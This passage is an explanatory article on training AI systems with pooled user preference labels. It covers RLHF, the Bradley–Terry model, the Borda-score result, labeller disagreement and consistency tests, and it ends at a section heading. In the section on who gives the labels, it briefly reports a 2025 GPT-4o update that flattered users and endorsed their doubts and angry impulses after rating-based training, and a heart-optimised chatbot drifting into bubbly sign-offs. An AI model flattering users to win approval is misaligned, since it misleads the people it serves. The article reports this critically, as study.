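# Why labels from individual users may not generalise to many users with different preferences

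## What is user-driven labelling, and what does it mean for it to generalise?

User-driven labelling means training an AI system on the judgements of the people who use it, or of paid workers who stand in for them. Each judgement, called a label, can be a rating, a correction or a thumbs up. Much of the research concerns comparisons, in which a person says which of two outputs is better. Developers use labels when nobody can write down a rule for good output. For example, most people can pick the more tactful of two emails, even though no one has a formula for writing a tactful email.

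Suppose a woman uses an assistant that drafts her emails. It offers two drafts each time, and she clicks the one she would rather send. She likes short messages without exclamation marks. After a few hundred clicks, a second program trained on her choices scores short, plain drafts higher than long, cheerful ones, and further training pushes the assistant towards drafts that score well. If the training overshoots and her emails become curt, she notices at once and starts clicking the longer draft.

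Now suppose ten thousand people use the assistant, and the developer runs the same procedure on everybody's clicks. Some of them want short emails too, but others write to customers who would find a two-line reply rude. Stable differences in what people want are called heterogeneous preferences, and they are distinct from labelling mistakes. The developer pools the labels, putting them all into one dataset without telling the model which user gave each one. The model still gives each draft one score, but it is no longer clear whose preferences that score represents.

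User-driven labelling has worked on a small scale for years. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 comparisons of video clips that were each a second or two long. They gave the feedback themselves, so they were judging behaviour they wanted. For a set of Atari games, they used contractors, and training on the contractors' labels often worked slightly worse than training on artificial labels based on the game's true score. They listed inconsistency between contractors labelling the same run as one possible reason.

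### Who gives the labels

Someone who trains a system for personal use both judges its output and benefits from it. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, reviews early systems of this kind under the name interactive machine learning. One of them, Crayons, lets users with no technical expertise brush over parts of a photograph to mark foreground and background. The program immediately redraws its outline, and the user paints again wherever the outline is wrong. Another, Wekinator, lets musicians build instruments by pairing gestures with sounds. A professional cellist found while training it that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Some students changed their goals to suit what the program could learn. So even one person's wishes can change during training, but that person is there to notice the change.

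*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a language-model agent that learns from its user's replies and corrections. Language models played the users: a "student" who wanted homework solutions that did not look machine-written, without bold text or numbered lists; a "teaching assistant" who wanted detailed grading; and a "teacher" who wanted warm comments. When each user had a separate model, the agent needed about 15 sessions on average before its opening reply pleased that user three times in a row, compared with about 10 when all three users shared one model.

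This result gives some support for pooling labels. But the student asked for solutions, the assistant for grades and the teacher for comments, so the task alone was probably enough to identify which preferences applied. Two students who gave the model the same homework but wanted opposite styles would have been a harder test.

Preference training for large language models began mostly with hired annotators. The standard historical example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors, chosen partly through a screening test, ranked answers to prompts that came largely from OpenAI's customers. The contractors had to guess what a customer had meant, and they could not see what the answer was for. The paper acknowledges that the model was shaped by the preferences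 of the labellers, the researchers who wrote the labelling instructions and, indirectly, the customers whose prompts were used. It does not present any of these groups as the right source of preferences. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) later raised the open question of whether preferences that people express at work, under instructions, carry over to the people who use the product.

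A company with a released product can collect labels directly from its users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta because expert annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. Their label was the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. About one reply in a thousand gets one. They trained a model to predict hearts and gave its score some weight alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts collected 28% more of them. Its tone also became more bubbly, and they warn that optimising too strongly for hearts can produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so a user who wanted help with a spreadsheet got a tone based on what other people had liked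 in other kinds of conversation.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The ratings were one of several changes, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had caused the problem in combination. The small group of users who tried the update before launch had liked it overall.

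In programming tools, the labels can be a by-product of work. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept or reject, and that model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses to its coding agent into reward signals and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The company is also exploring versions for particular organisations, whose coding patterns differ from those of most users, which suggests that one pooled model does not suit everyone equally.

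Developers mix these settings in practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from comparisons made by trained annotators. The team found users' reactions too noisy for that role, even after heavy filtering, and used only two of them (whether the user kept talking and whether they gave a thumbs up) to help select training examples.

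### From a comparison to a trained model

Many of these systems build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, called the reference model. The developer gives this model a prompt *x*, samples two answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, and asks a person to choose between them.

The next step needs an assumption about how choices relate to wants. Call the value that a given person places on a given output that person's utility, and treat it as a number. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference between two such numbers. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, with *r* for the score:

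$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If the two answers score the same, the chance is 50%. If the first scores one point more, the chance is 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to every answer to the same prompt would change none of the predictions. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

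Nobody observes *r*, so the developer estimates it. A neural network reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and training adjusts the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the formula. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. In symbols, the network minimises

$$-\,\text{average of } \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *y*_w is the answer the person chose, *y*_l is the one the person rejected, and σ is the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve that turned a gap of 1 into 73%. If a pair came up a hundred times and the first answer won 73 of them, the best-fitting gap would be almost exactly 1. Real datasets rarely repeat a pair so often. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields from 6 to 36 comparisons at a stroke, but for reasons of cost only one contractor judged most of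 them. The network fills the gaps by giving similar scores to similar texts. The result is the reward model.

In the last step the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \text{average } r(x,y) \;-\; \lambda \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*_KL, measures how far π's answer probabilities have moved from π_ref's, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what people compared. Without the penalty, π also tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

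The exact solution to this objective multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by *e* to the power *r*/λ, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Take two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, with a score gap of 1. At λ = 1, the trained model picks the better-scoring answer 73% of the time, the same rate as the labellers. At λ = 0.1, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1. A weak penalty therefore turns a moderate preference in the comparisons into a near-certainty in the trained model's answers, and the 27% of labellers who chose the other answer will hardly ever see it.

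Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not train a separate reward model. It writes the score in terms of the language model's probabilities and fits those directly to the comparisons. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and its objective has the same optimum as RLHF's, so the same questions about pooled labels apply.

### One utility function, many judges

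The function *r*(*x*, *y*) takes a prompt and an answer as inputs, but not the person who is judging. This is not a problem for the woman with her emails, because she is the only judge and *r* estimates her utility. Christiano and colleagues also wrote their version for a single judge, describing the probability that "the human" prefers one clip to another, even though contractors supplied many of the labels.

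A developer who pools labels from many users fits the reward model as if one person had made every choice. One user who wavers might pick a short draft over a long one 73 times out of 100. In a group of a hundred users who each choose once, 73 might always want the short draft and 27 always want the long one. The tallies are the same, so the reward model scores the short draft 1 higher than the long one in both cases. That gap fairly describes the wavering user's mild preference, but nobody in the group has a mild preference. Lambert and colleagues list presumptions of RLHF, meaning premises that practitioners rely on without stating them. One is that a single model can represent many users' preferences by aggregating them.

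Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, named this missing information "hidden context". They define it as anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model as input. The labeller's identity matters most for pooling, but hidden context also includes the day of the week, if people's tastes vary with it, and a labeller's passing lapses of judgement. Another example is the instruction a labeller was following, as when a developer merges comparisons that reward helpfulness with others that reward harmlessness.

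In their notation, a person's utility is *u*(*a*, *z*), where *a* is the output and *z* is the hidden context. The reward model is a function of *a* alone, fitted to comparisons pooled across different values of *z*. In the pooled data, the rate at which *a* beats *b* is the share of people for whom *u*(*a*, *z*) exceeds *u*(*b*, *z*), with ties counting half. This rate doesn't reflect how much more each person values *a*. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when every pair of outputs is equally likely to come up, the fitted scores rank outputs by Borda score, the average share of comparisons an output wins against the others.

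They give the example of an assistant that helps American high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful, including whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. If 80% of the customers come from high-income families, most comparisons will favour other content, and training will make the assistant mention the grant less. The majority will get slightly more relevant answers, but the students who lose the information will be those who needed it to see how they could afford college at all.

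### Three meanings of "generalise"

In ordinary machine learning, a model generalises if it does well on inputs that were not in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, though hired labellers still judged the answers. With pooled labels, the question is whether a model generalises across people. That can mean several things, and a model can generalise in one sense but not another.

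Generalising can mean *matching the average wishes of those who labelled*, measured by the mean of all users' utilities for an output. In the college example, suppose that reading about the grant lowers each high-income student's utility by 1 point, because it wastes their time, and raises each low-income student's by 10. With these made-up numbers, the average effect of including it is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10, a gain of 1.2 points. The assistant should therefore include it, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so a model that follows them fails even by this average measure.

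Generalising can also mean *serving each of the people who labelled*. If the benefit to a low-income student were 3 points instead of 10, including the grant would lose 0.2 points on average, so leaving it out would be better on average. But low-income students, who are one in five, would still be worse off without it, and an evaluation that reports only the mean would not show that. No single answer policy suits both groups unless the assistant can find out which kind of student it is talking to.

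Generalising can also mean *serving people who gave no labels*. Whether a model does this well depends on who labelled and how they differ from everyone else, so it could fit its labellers perfectly and still fail. In released products, it can be hard to tell people who labelled from people who didn't. In the data that Han and colleagues used, any reply without a heart counts as a negative example, so a user who never taps hearts appears to have labelled every reply negatively, even if she was pleased.

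In an early check on people outside the training data, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted that group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. The drop is small, but all five groups worked on the same project under the same instructions. Separate workers, from the same vendors but not given the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. Neither test included the customers who had written the prompts.

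## Is disagreement between labellers error or a real difference in preference?

The InstructGPT reward model predicted only 72.4% of its own labellers' choices. Some of the misses were probably unavoidable, because labellers often disagree with one another. A developer can treat this disagreement as error, which more labels will average out, or as a real difference in preference, which more labels will not remove. If it is mostly error, pooling their labels does little harm, because the labellers want the same thing.

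A single label rarely shows whether a disagreement is an error or a real difference in preference. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had 300 people compare chatbot answers that were blurred until they moved a mouse over the text, so the researchers could see which words each person read. One prompt asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other drifted into using mayonnaise as a weapon. One annotator lingered on the phrase about the weapon and then chose that answer. They may have misunderstood the task, or they may have enjoyed the joke.

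### How often labellers disagree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two labellers choose the same answer. With two options, people flipping coins would agree half the time, so many researchers report a figure that corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa measures how much labellers agree beyond chance. It is 0 when they agree only as often as they would by choosing at random, and 1 when they always agree. If labellers agree on 72% of two-way choices and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is (0.72 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and can be used with several labellers per item. Weighted versions of kappa treat opposite answers as a bigger disagreement than "slightly better" against "much better".

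The best-known early figures on labeller disagreement come from a 2020 dataset of comparisons between summaries. Gooding and Mansoor re-examined this dataset in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two newer datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which were originally released with only combined labels. *TaP* (2025) reports a smaller check on 300 prompts.

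| Data | Labels | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (2020) | Researchers and crowd workers | Raw agreement, chance 50% | 72% overall; about 65% on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest |
| MultiPref | Four people per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five people per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.39 |
| *TaP* | Win, lose or tie on 300 prompts | Raw agreement | Nearly 80% |

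Much of the variation in labeller agreement across datasets comes from the pairs being compared. Gooding and Mansoor show one pair of summaries on which 22 people voted the same way, and another, about a road trip, that split them 11 to 11. Agreement also depends on who does the labelling. In the *TaP* check, language models labelling the same items agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, so a developer who replaces people with models will see less disagreement even though no user's preferences have changed.

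Agreement rates alone don't show whether labellers disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different answers. Suppose everyone wants the same answer but clicks the wrong one 17% of the time. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%, of the time. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 83% of people consistently want one answer and 17% want the other. Two people picked at random would also agree about 72% of the time.

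Datasets that record who gave each label provide more evidence about whether disagreement is error or a real difference in preference. PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) identifies who made each of its 27,172 comparisons, but it has only one annotator per prompt, so it can't be used to compare two people's choices on the same pair. To fill this gap, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduced a larger dataset, Community Alignment. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons.

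The same team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who each chose one of four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. For most prompts, the researchers had prepared two answers at opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional against secular, and a balanced one. In every country, people's average positions centred on the balanced answer, but a substantial share fell clearly on each side. Some of that spread is due to chance. If the prompts were split evenly, each person saw about seven per dimension, and someone choosing at random among the prepared answers would typically have an average position about 0.15 from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale. There would be stronger evidence of stable differences if people's choices on half the prompts predicted their choices on the other half.

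The survey also shows that agreement depends on which answers people can choose from. In 60 to 80% of cases, four answers sampled from a language model in the usual way included none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards security and survival. A grieving user who wants religious comfort and one who wants secular comfort may well agree on which of two secular replies is better.

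### The crowdsourcing view: one true label

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for combining labels from unreliable workers. It assumes that every item has one true label and every worker has an error rate. Both are unknown at the start, so the method alternates between estimating them. It first guesses the true labels, for instance by taking the majority's answers, and scores each worker against that guess. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to workers who scored well, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes a long line of crowdsourcing methods based on Dawid and Skene's.

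Suppose five users of the email assistant each compare the same ten pairs of drafts, each pairing a short draft with a long one. Ana, Ben and Cleo want short drafts, but each clicks the wrong draft once, on a different pair. Dev and Elif want long drafts and make no mistakes. The short draft wins three to two on seven pairs, and the long draft wins three to two on the three pairs with a mistake. Based on the majority vote, the first guess is that the short draft is truly better on seven pairs and the long draft on three.

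Against this guess, Ana, Ben and Cleo are each right on eight pairs out of ten, and Dev and Elif on three. In a simple version with one error rate per worker, Ana's 80% means that her vote multiplies the odds on her chosen draft by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Dev's 30% multiplies the odds on his chosen draft by 0.3/0.7. That is less than 1, so when he votes for the long draft, he raises the odds on the short one by a factor of 7/3. On the pair where Ana slipped, Ben and Cleo voted for the short draft and everyone else for the long one. Starting from even odds, the odds on the short draft are now

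$$4 \times 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{7}{3} \times \tfrac{7}{3} \approx 22 \text{ to } 1$$

The short draft now wins all ten pairs. In the next round, Ana, Ben and Cleo score 90%, and Dev and Elif score zero. The method now rates Dev and Elif as the least reliable workers, although they are the only two who never made a mistake, and it counts their votes as evidence for the drafts they dislike.

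When a question has a correct answer, it is right to treat disagreement between labellers as error. One of Erskine and colleagues' test tasks, for example, is controlling blood sugar in a type 1 diabetes simulator. A trainer who approves a dose that would endanger the patient is mistaken, and their labels should count for less. Careless labelling is also common. De Langis and colleagues found that people disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers, and that those who went back and re-read tended to agree more with other annotators. In the 2020 summary data, agreement between researchers rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons. Some researchers may have deferred to others, but such a large rise suggests that many of the original disagreements were oversights.

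The method fails when there is no correct answer, as with Dev and Elif. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, built a modern relative of it for training simulated robots. They add a trust value α for each labeller *k* to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(k \text{ prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r(y_1) - r(y_2))\big)$$

A positive trust value means the model follows the labeller's choices, a value near zero means it ignores them, and a negative value means it reverses them. In simulations with three reliable labellers and one contrarian, who tended to choose the opposite, the method recovered the true ranking in all 200 runs. It gave the reliable labellers an average trust of about 0.84 and the contrarian about −0.84. With one reliable labeller and three contrarians, it recovered the true ranking in none of 200 runs.

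It is impossible to tell from the labels alone which camp is right, because reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The larger camp determines the signs early in training. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that this is a majority rule and does not guarantee a correct result. Their simulations had a true score, so the contrarian was wrong by design. But a person with the opposite taste would produce the same labels and get the same negative trust value.

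### What labellers disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked at pairs of answers where labellers disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The team read samples of them and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, with some pairs falling into several.

Length was the most common cause of disagreement, contributing to 38% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For instance, labellers disagreed over whether a question about giving a gold or a silver necklace needed 356 words or 53. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% respectively, and taste, mostly in creative writing, to 14% and 22%. In about a fifth of contested pairs in each dataset, the prompt could be read in more than one way. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", for example,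 one answer described the database in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt. Refusals divided labellers often in MultiPref but rarely in HelpSteer2. Factual errors and other faults in the answers contributed to 14% of contested pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, rather than labelling mistakes, explain most of the disagreement. Their evidence is indirect because they inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the labellers, and they agreed only moderately with one another about those causes (kappa just under 0.6). They also collected no new labels, so they could not check whether labellers would choose the same answer again.

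They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the majority's choices and, separately, on every individual label. If labellers split evenly on a pair, the two answers should get the same score. But both kinds of model scored the answers in contested pairs about as far apart as those in pairs that labellers agreed on. This result does not depend on why the labellers disagreed.

The researchers then tested whether a small score gap could identify a strongly contested pair, using a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. One possible reason is that labellers as a whole tend to prefer longer answers. A model that learns this will give the longer answer a clearly higher score, even on pairs where labellers disagree because of length. Further training can then produce an assistant that nearly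 always writes the longer answer. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each answer did somewhat better, at 0.55 to 0.65.

Labellers may disagree on some pairs without caring much which answer is chosen, because a comparison forces them to choose even when they would be happy with either. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers had majority support. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards answers that are valid within different cultural frames. For example, Malaysia's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

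The 79% figure is weaker evidence for cultural differences than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If each person had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable, and if they are forced to choose between two of them, their choices can look like a conflict in the data.

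### The case that many labels express no preference

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption that labellers have preferences to report, which is shared by those who see disagreement as error and those who see it as a real difference. The paper cites decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not hold. In a 1964 study, for example, people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave answers that were barely related. Other experiments found that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

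Labels can be sorted into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer with no preference behind it, given because the task requires one. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A *constructed preference* is formed on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. Another participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A *measurement artefact* comes from a failure in the labelling process, as when someone gave 47 and later 1 to a reply that repeated the user's message. Only the fourth type, a *genuine preference*, reflects what the person values, and even that may not be fully formed.

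Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests to tell error from a real difference in preference. The first shows a labeller the same item later, and a changed answer suggests a non-attitude (no settled preference). The second rewords the item without changing its meaning, to catch preferences that depend on the wording. The third swaps the order of the two answers, to catch people who favour a position on the screen. The fourth checks whether someone's answers to different questions about the same value are consistent.

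They applied parts of this scheme to existing data. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they looked only at inconsistent ratings, these numbers do not measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The overall rate of inconsistency is also unclear. The main text reports that 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) were inconsistent, while an appendix using the same similarity threshold reports 55% of a far larger set.

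The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 100 people of how harmful various prompts are. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. This is good evidence that wording affects some people's judgements, but it comes from only three pairs of prompts.

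In their study, removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The study measured consistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as animal cruelty, with how much they varied within random groups of prompts. It did not use repeated ratings of the same prompt. An annotator who thinks carefully and rates mild teasing low and prolonged torture high therefore counts as less consistent than one who gives every prompt about animal cruelty the same high score.

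The less consistent half of labellers also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points out of 100 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgements make the pooled rating more permissive. It could equally mean that the filter removed careful labellers with more lenient standards, and so discarded a real difference in preference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting labels by consistency improves reward models.

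They also answer the objection that a better statistical model of noise could account for this variation. They agree that if someone picks one answer in 75% of contexts, training can reasonably treat this as a weak preference. But a single noise term would treat a person with no opinion the same as a person whose opinion depends on the wording. They accept that labellers probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

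None of the four consistency tests can detect when labellers understand the question differently. Suppose a user writes that she has failed her driving test. One reply lists common faults and explains how to rebook, and the other consoles her. Two labellers would both want consolation in her place, but they are asked which reply is more "helpful". One takes this to mean informative and picks the list, while the other takes it to mean supportive and picks the consolation. Each would make the same choice again next week, so the data can't distinguish them from two people who want different things. If a developer then gave each of them a separate model, the first labeller would get lists when they wanted comfort. Some of the disagreement in HelpSteer2 may be of this kind, since its labellers scored answers for overall helpfulness.

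### Telling error from preference

The most useful test is to ask the same people again. In the example with a 17% error rate, a person's second answer would match their first 72% of the time, the same rate at which two different people agree. In the example with a stable minority, everyone would repeat their first answer, but two people would still agree only 72% of the time. If people agree with themselves much more than with each other, the gap reflects stable differences. The delay between the two rounds has to be long enough that people don't just remember their first answers.

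There is still little direct evidence of this kind. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. Their choices were more consistent when they had marked an answer "much better" than when they had marked it "slightly better". The "slightly better" choices were so unstable that the researchers left them out of their main tests. This suggests that the strength of a preference helps indicate whether it is real. Labellers had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Real differences are most likely in these pairs, which are fewer than the 39% and 24% that count as contested.

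In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. Agreement between people was modest, with alpha between 0.33 and 0.61, but every repeated rating was within one point of the original. This is consistent with stable differences between people, although one point is a generous margin on such a short scale. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rated the same images again after six months, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 between the two rounds. The paper attributes the changes to the annotator becoming more alert to errors in how the images represented the community, so they reflect learning rather than labelling mistakes or a fixed preference.

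A retest cannot show whether labellers want different things or read the question differently. To find out, developers need to ask people why they chose as they did, or what they took the instructions to mean. Community Alignment includes written explanations for 44% of its comparisons. For retests, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

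| Source of disagreement | How to recognise it | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake on a question with a correct answer | The person corrects it on a second look or after discussion | More votes per item, or weighting by reliability |
| No real preference | Answers change on a retest | A "no preference" option; less weight in training |
| Preference that depends on presentation | Answers change with wording or order | Neutral wording and random order |
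| Different readings of the instructions | Answers are stable, but people explain them by different standards | Clearer instructions, or a separate question for each quality |
| Unclear prompt | Labellers assume that the user wanted different things | More context, or an assistant that asks the user |
| Several acceptable answers | People accept both when they are allowed to | A record of which answers are acceptable |
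| Different wants | Answers are stable and people read the question the same way | Labels that keep the labeller's identity, for personalisation or an explicit rule for combining them |

Deleting every contested pair is simpler, but it can make a reward model less accurate, even at predicting the majority's preference. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 summary comparisons each, choosing the pairs by how far labellers had agreed on them. The model trained on the most contested pairs did clearly worst. The model trained on a mixture of contested and agreed pairs was the most accurate, ahead of the one trained only on the pairs with the highest agreement. In those pairs, one summary tends to be plainly better, so a model learns little from them about close calls.

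## What objective does a model learn from pooled comparisons?

Suppose a developer keeps the contested pairs, and the labellers who disagree on them really want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the labellers' pooled comparisons settles the disagreement by Borda score, even though nobody chose that rule. Their short proof also shows when the rule breaks down.

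### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda score

Take one prompt and a fixed list of *n* outputs. Let *P*(*a*, *c*) be the share of comparisons in which people choose output *a* over output *c*. The Borda score of *a* is

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{c \neq a} P(a,c)$$

The reward model gives each output a score *r* and predicts that *a* beats *c* with probability σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*c*)). Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose it raises *r*(*a*) slightly. The comparisons that *a* won become more probable, and the ones it lost become less probable. Differentiating the log of the Bradley–Terry formula gives the net effect for each rival *c*:

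$$P(a,c) - \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)$$

This is the observed win rate minus the predicted one. If *a* beats *c* 70% of the time and the model predicts 60%, raising *r*(*a*) improves the fit. If the model predicts 80%, raising *r*(*a*) makes the fit worse. At the best fit no small change helps, so for every output these differences add up to zero across its rivals:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a,c)$$

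Each output's average predicted win rate therefore equals its average observed win rate, which is its Borda score. Predictions for particular pairs can still be wrong, as long as each output's errors cancel out.

The remaining step is to show that a higher score goes with a higher average predicted win rate. Two outputs face slightly different rivals, because neither meets itself. To even this out, pretend that each output also meets a copy of itself and wins half the time, which adds ½ to both sides of the equation. Every output now faces the same list, and the left-hand side is *f*(*r*(*a*)), where

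$$f(t) = \sum_{c} \sigma\big(t - r(c)\big)$$

Every term in this sum rises with *t*, so *f* does too. If *r*(*a*) > *r*(*b*), then *f*(*r*(*a*)) > *f*(*r*(*b*)), so *a* has the higher Borda score. The converse follows by the same reasoning.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace win-rate matching to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered the method.

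### What the theorem assumes

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data in which every pair of outputs is equally likely to be compared. The last step of the proof needs an assumption like this because it compares outputs that have been judged against the same alternatives. Otherwise, a poor output could win often because it was mostly paired with other poor outputs, just as a weak sports team can have a good record if it mostly plays other weak teams. Halpern and colleagues give a more general version, in which some outputs come up more often than others but both members of each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. The Borda score then gives more weight to comparisons with the outputs that come up more often.

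The theorem also assumes that the reward model can give every output whatever score fits best. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. Suppose everyone prefers a polite draft to a rude one that is a few words shorter, but in most other pairs people choose the shorter draft. A reward model that could measure only length would score the rude draft higher, even though every labeller prefers the polite one. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that reward models with a fixed set of features can fail in this way, and a later extension of the proof to richer models. Borda scores never fail in this way when each person's choices follow a consistent ranking, because anyone who prefers the rude draft to a third draft must also prefer the polite draft to that third draft.

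A smaller problem arises when an output wins every comparison. Raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. A small penalty on large scores fixes this, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking still follows the Borda score.

Finally, the developer has to train on the individual labels. Many developers first replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then follows the Copeland rule, a different voting rule that ranks outputs by how many others they beat by majority vote, so a 51% win counts the same as a 99% win. Something similar happens when each pair has only one label, because one label can't show the size of a majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities in that case, but the "majority" is then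 the one person who labelled the pair. The voting rule also depends on the training loss. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs alternative losses that correspond to other voting rules.

### Strength of preference drops out

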